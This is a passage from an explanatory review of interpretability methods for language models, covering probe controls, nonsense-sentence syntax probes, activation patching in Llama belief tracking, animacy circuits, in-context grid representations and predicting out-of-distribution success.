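| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the second would have done nearly as well on almost any task, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. In the login experiment, random labels also revealed that probes on the early layers were partly memorising the phrasing of the records. The experimenter therefore relied on layer 18, although layer 4 had the highest accuracy.

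The control has its own problems. It always gives a word the same label, even a word like "love", which is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best strategy for such a task is memorisation, which makes it very unlike a real question about language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the activations came from a randomised model. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends partly on the activations, so subtracting it removes more than the probe's contribution.

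Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as a standard check. A more precise control randomises the labels but preserves the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a model's activations. A probe might do this just by detecting an activation's position and learning how often that position led to success. One set of control probes therefore learned from labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. The probes were compared by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 means guessing. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by about 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 with Llama 3.1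 8B, and position alone can't explain these gaps.

### Nonsense sentences

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree, with lines linking words that depend on each other. In "the chef baked the pizza", "baked" links to both "chef" and "pizza". Some probes can recover many of these links from a model's activations, which people have often cited as evidence that the models represent syntax. But a probe could also find the links from meaning, since chefs bake and pizzas get baked.

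*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words had replaced many of the real ones. The share of grammatical links between words that one probe found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. That probe still did 20.4 points better with BERT than with a baseline that had information only about each word and its position. With the other probe, GPT-2 scored slightly lower than a program that links every word to the next one.

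Unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason the invented words caused trouble, and the probes were evidently using meaning. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Simon Chervenak used real words in nonsensical sentences like "The desk considered the sincerest airplane", and the share of links that a probe found in BERT's activations still fell from 76.4 to 52.4 percent. On the 68 sentences whose structure two human judges had confirmed, it fell from 78.2 to 56.6 percent.

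This doesn't show that BERT lacks syntax. The probes trained on sentences where meaning was a reliable guide, so they may have learned to depend on it even if BERT also represented syntax separately. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell recommend both training and testing probes on nonsense sentences.

### Hidden variables behind the text

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) ask whether a model trained on a text comes to represent any hidden variables in the process that generated the text. Such variables help to explain the words but never appear among them.

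Researchers trained a model from scratch on a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each example included the robot's starting situation, its final situation and the instructions, but not the situations in between. The researchers then tested whether a probe could read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each instruction.

The probe might have cheated by reading the instructions from the activations and working out the robot's movements itself. Jin and Rinard therefore trained other probes to find where the robot would be if "turn left", "turn right" and "move" had exchanged meanings. A probe that did all the work itself should find this equally easy, whereas a model that had learned the real meanings would help only with the real positions. So they calculated

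model's contribution = accuracy with the real meanings − accuracy with the exchanged meanings

The contribution was often small, but it was positive in every comparison, which is good evidence that the model had learned something about states it never saw described. The largest probe got about 51 percent right at steps where some training programs had ended, and the model contributed about 15 points of that. At other steps the probe got about 58 percent right, but the model contributed only about 7 points. Someone comparing only the accuracies would have concluded that the model represented the second group better.

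This control requires an alternative set of rules as complicated as the real one. Such rules are easy to invent for a robot in artificial training text, but it's hard to see what they would be for parts of speech, or for what makes an animal the kind it is.

### Changing an activation

A good probe can show that a model has some information, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, copied activations from one run of a model into another. Their 2025 study examined how Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of which character did what to which object. A typical intervention has four steps:

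1. Run the model on a story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee".
2. Run it on a second story in which Carla fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with water. The same question now gets the answer "tea".
3. Take the activation of the last token of the second prompt, at one layer, and put it in place of the corresponding activation in the first run.
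4. Let the first run continue from that layer and see what it answers.

If the copied activation contains the word "tea", the answer should become "tea". But it might instead contain something like "the first drink", because tea is the first drink in the second story. The first drink in the original story is Bob's beer, so the answer should then be "beer".

| Layer of the copied activation | Answer it tends to produce | What it seems to carry |
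|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | "The first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word "tea" |

"Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories and doesn't appear in the second. An association between Carla, cups and coffee could hardly produce this answer. Llama apparently labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance, uses the labels to find which drink the question is about, and only then retrieves the word.

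Labels like these would work just as well for a list of boxes and their contents, so they don't amount to a theory of minds. Another experiment in the study comes closer to showing one. In a story where Carla cannot see what Bob does, Llama answers "unknown" when asked what she believes is in his bottle. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which Carla can see Bob and copied the activations of the sentence about who can see whom into the first story. When they did this between layers 10 and 23, the answer changed to the drink in Bob's bottle, as it should if Llama infers people's beliefs from what they can see.

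The stories all followed one simple template, and the instructions told Llama to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. Prakash and colleagues also excluded the few stories that Llama got wrong, and they couldn't establish exactly what information it retrieves about the character Carla can see. So the experiment shows how Llama succeeds on these stories, but not whether it would use the same method on others, such as stories with the transparent containers that earlier models had trouble with.

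### Tracing an animacy circuit

A circuit is a set of components in a model, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Punzo and colleagues looked for one behind the animacy judgments in their behavioural test, using the pairs that each model had passed. They ran a model on both openings in a pair, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". They then copied the signals on selected connections from the first run into the second and measured how far the predictions moved towards people:

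faithfulness = (score after copying − score for "blinded") / (score for "examined" − score for "blinded")

The score is the model's average preference for words for people over words for things. If the score was 2 for "examined" and −2 for "blinded", and copying raised the second score to 1.4, the faithfulness would be 3.4/4, or 0.85. Punzo and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. It contained 1.74 percent of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13 percent in the other three models. Randomly chosen connections restored almost nothing. Removing the 20 most important connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model.

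So the circuits were real, but they didn't always work in new settings. The table shows how often each circuit favoured the right kind of word in three such settings, with the whole model's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | New sentences (%) | Named people and things (%) | Both changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95 (85) | 69 (100) | 5 (86) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 (92) | 83 (100) | 47 (84) |
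| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 (89) | 89 (100) | 17 (94) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33 (84) | 79 (100) | 52 (94) |

With both changes, the whole models still did well while their circuits mostly failed, so other parts of the models must have contributed. If a model had a single general representation of what is alive, we would expect the same circuit to matter in all these settings.

We also can't tell from finding a circuit whether it implements a theory or an association. In all four models, activations at the first layer already separated verbs like "examined" from verbs like "blinded". A learned link between certain verbs and words for people could trigger the circuit without anything we would call knowledge of living things.

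### Represented but not used

Researchers have also looked inside models for meanings that only the prompt defines. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, introduced the invisible grids that a later study used to test GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words from a walk around one of these grids. As the list grew, the activations of words that were next to each other on the grid became more alike, until a plot of the activations looked like the grid.

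The researchers then arranged the days of the week in a circle in the wrong order. The days still formed their usual circle in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the new circle appeared in the next two. Given enough examples, Llama followed the new order in its predictions anyway, so a model can evidently act on a new meaning without erasing the old one.

Park and colleagues took the grid as a sign that the model had worked out the structure and was using it to predict the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 reply, offers a simpler explanation. Models have components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. On these lists, that always produces a valid neighbour without a map. Switching off the 32 strongest of these components reduced accuracy from about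 90 to 40 percent, whereas switching off 32 components at random left it at about 85 percent.

The grid in the activations could be a side effect. Other components mix some of the previous word's activation into the current one, and the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, this gives roughly

new vector for a word = its own vector + the average of its neighbours' vectors

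Applying this formula once to 16 random vectors produced a clear grid. In Llama, switching off the components that attend to the previous word disrupted the grid. Switching off the ones that predict a repeated sequence lowered accuracy but left the grid intact. The explanation is incomplete, because the mixing should begin with the first few words but the grid appears only much later.

Lepori and colleagues showed more directly that such a representation can go unused. In the open models they tested, from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, activations also came to resemble the grid. When the list was in the user's message instead of the model's own partly written reply, the models became much worse at continuing it, although their activations matched the grid just as well. They also struggled to apply a rule such as "two squares down", scoring about 40 percent at best on a four-by-four grid,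 whereas some scored over 75 percent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. The models could learn the rule and had the grid in their activations, but mostly failed to combine the two, and a probe that found the grid would not have revealed this failure.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar inputs

If a model gets its answers by using a certain variable, checking that variable should help predict whether the model will answer an unfamiliar question correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), using Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks. In one task, William and Elizabeth are working at a school, and William decides to give a computer to someone. The model has to supply the name that appears only once, Elizabeth.

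Earlier research had identified a relevant variable, whether the repeated name came first or second. To check the model's answer to a new question, Huang and colleagues copied this variable from that question into several others that the model had already answered correctly. If the answers to those questions changed as the variable implied, the researchers predicted that the new answer was right.

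They compared this method with the model's confidence in its own answer, and with an ordinary probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the last token of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for the name task and a task of deciding whether a price falls within a range.

| Method | Usual names | Names in another language | Usual prices | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
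| Copying the variable | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Model's confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The ordinary probe was the best of the three on familiar prices but little better than guessing once the currency format changed. It had presumably learned features that correlated with right answers but didn't cause them. Copying the variable gave the best predictions in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and improved AUROC by an average of 13.84 percent over earlier methods.

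This is some of the best evidence that internal measurements can reveal more than a test score does. By measuring the variable, an experimenter can come close to predicting which unfamiliar names will cause trouble, which isn't possible from a score on familiar names. But the method only works if somebody already has a good idea of how the model solves the task. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, which have little in common except their format, it did no better than the model's own confidence. It also assumed that the variable lies along straight directions in the activations. HIPE's graph would be a natural place to try the method, since the graph specifies in advance which variables should matter for a mop.

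### Side effects of an intervention

An intervention on activations may change more than the experimenter intended. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) describes the aim as damaging one property as much as possible and the others as little as possible. Its method adjusts an activation until a probe reads a different value from it. But the result may be an activation that no sentence would ever produce, and the model might then give a strange answer for that reason rather than because of the property's role.

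Copying activations from a real run reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the rest of the model is still processing a different story. Researchers can check for general damage by making a change of similar size somewhere irrelevant, as the grid experimenters did when they switched off random components. They can also predict the specific new answer a change should cause. General damage might stop Llama from producing "coffee", but it would be unlikely to make it produce "beer" so consistently.

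The opposite problem is that a model may recover information that an experimenter has removed. In earlier work described by Davies and colleagues, researchers removed grammatical information from BERT's early layers, but later layers recovered it. So if a model's answer doesn't change after such a removal, the model may still have used the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity. As its main title suggests, an experimenter can train a new probe after the removal to see whether the information is still there.

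### Models that outsiders can't open

Outside researchers cannot use any of these methods when a company keeps a model's weights private. Lepori and colleagues could examine Gemma's activations but not those of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a list of words. They counted any mention of a grid of the right size as correct, even if the model had put the words in the wrong squares, and the models still sometimes failed. A wrong description might mean that Gemini had not worked out the grid, or only that it could not describe it.
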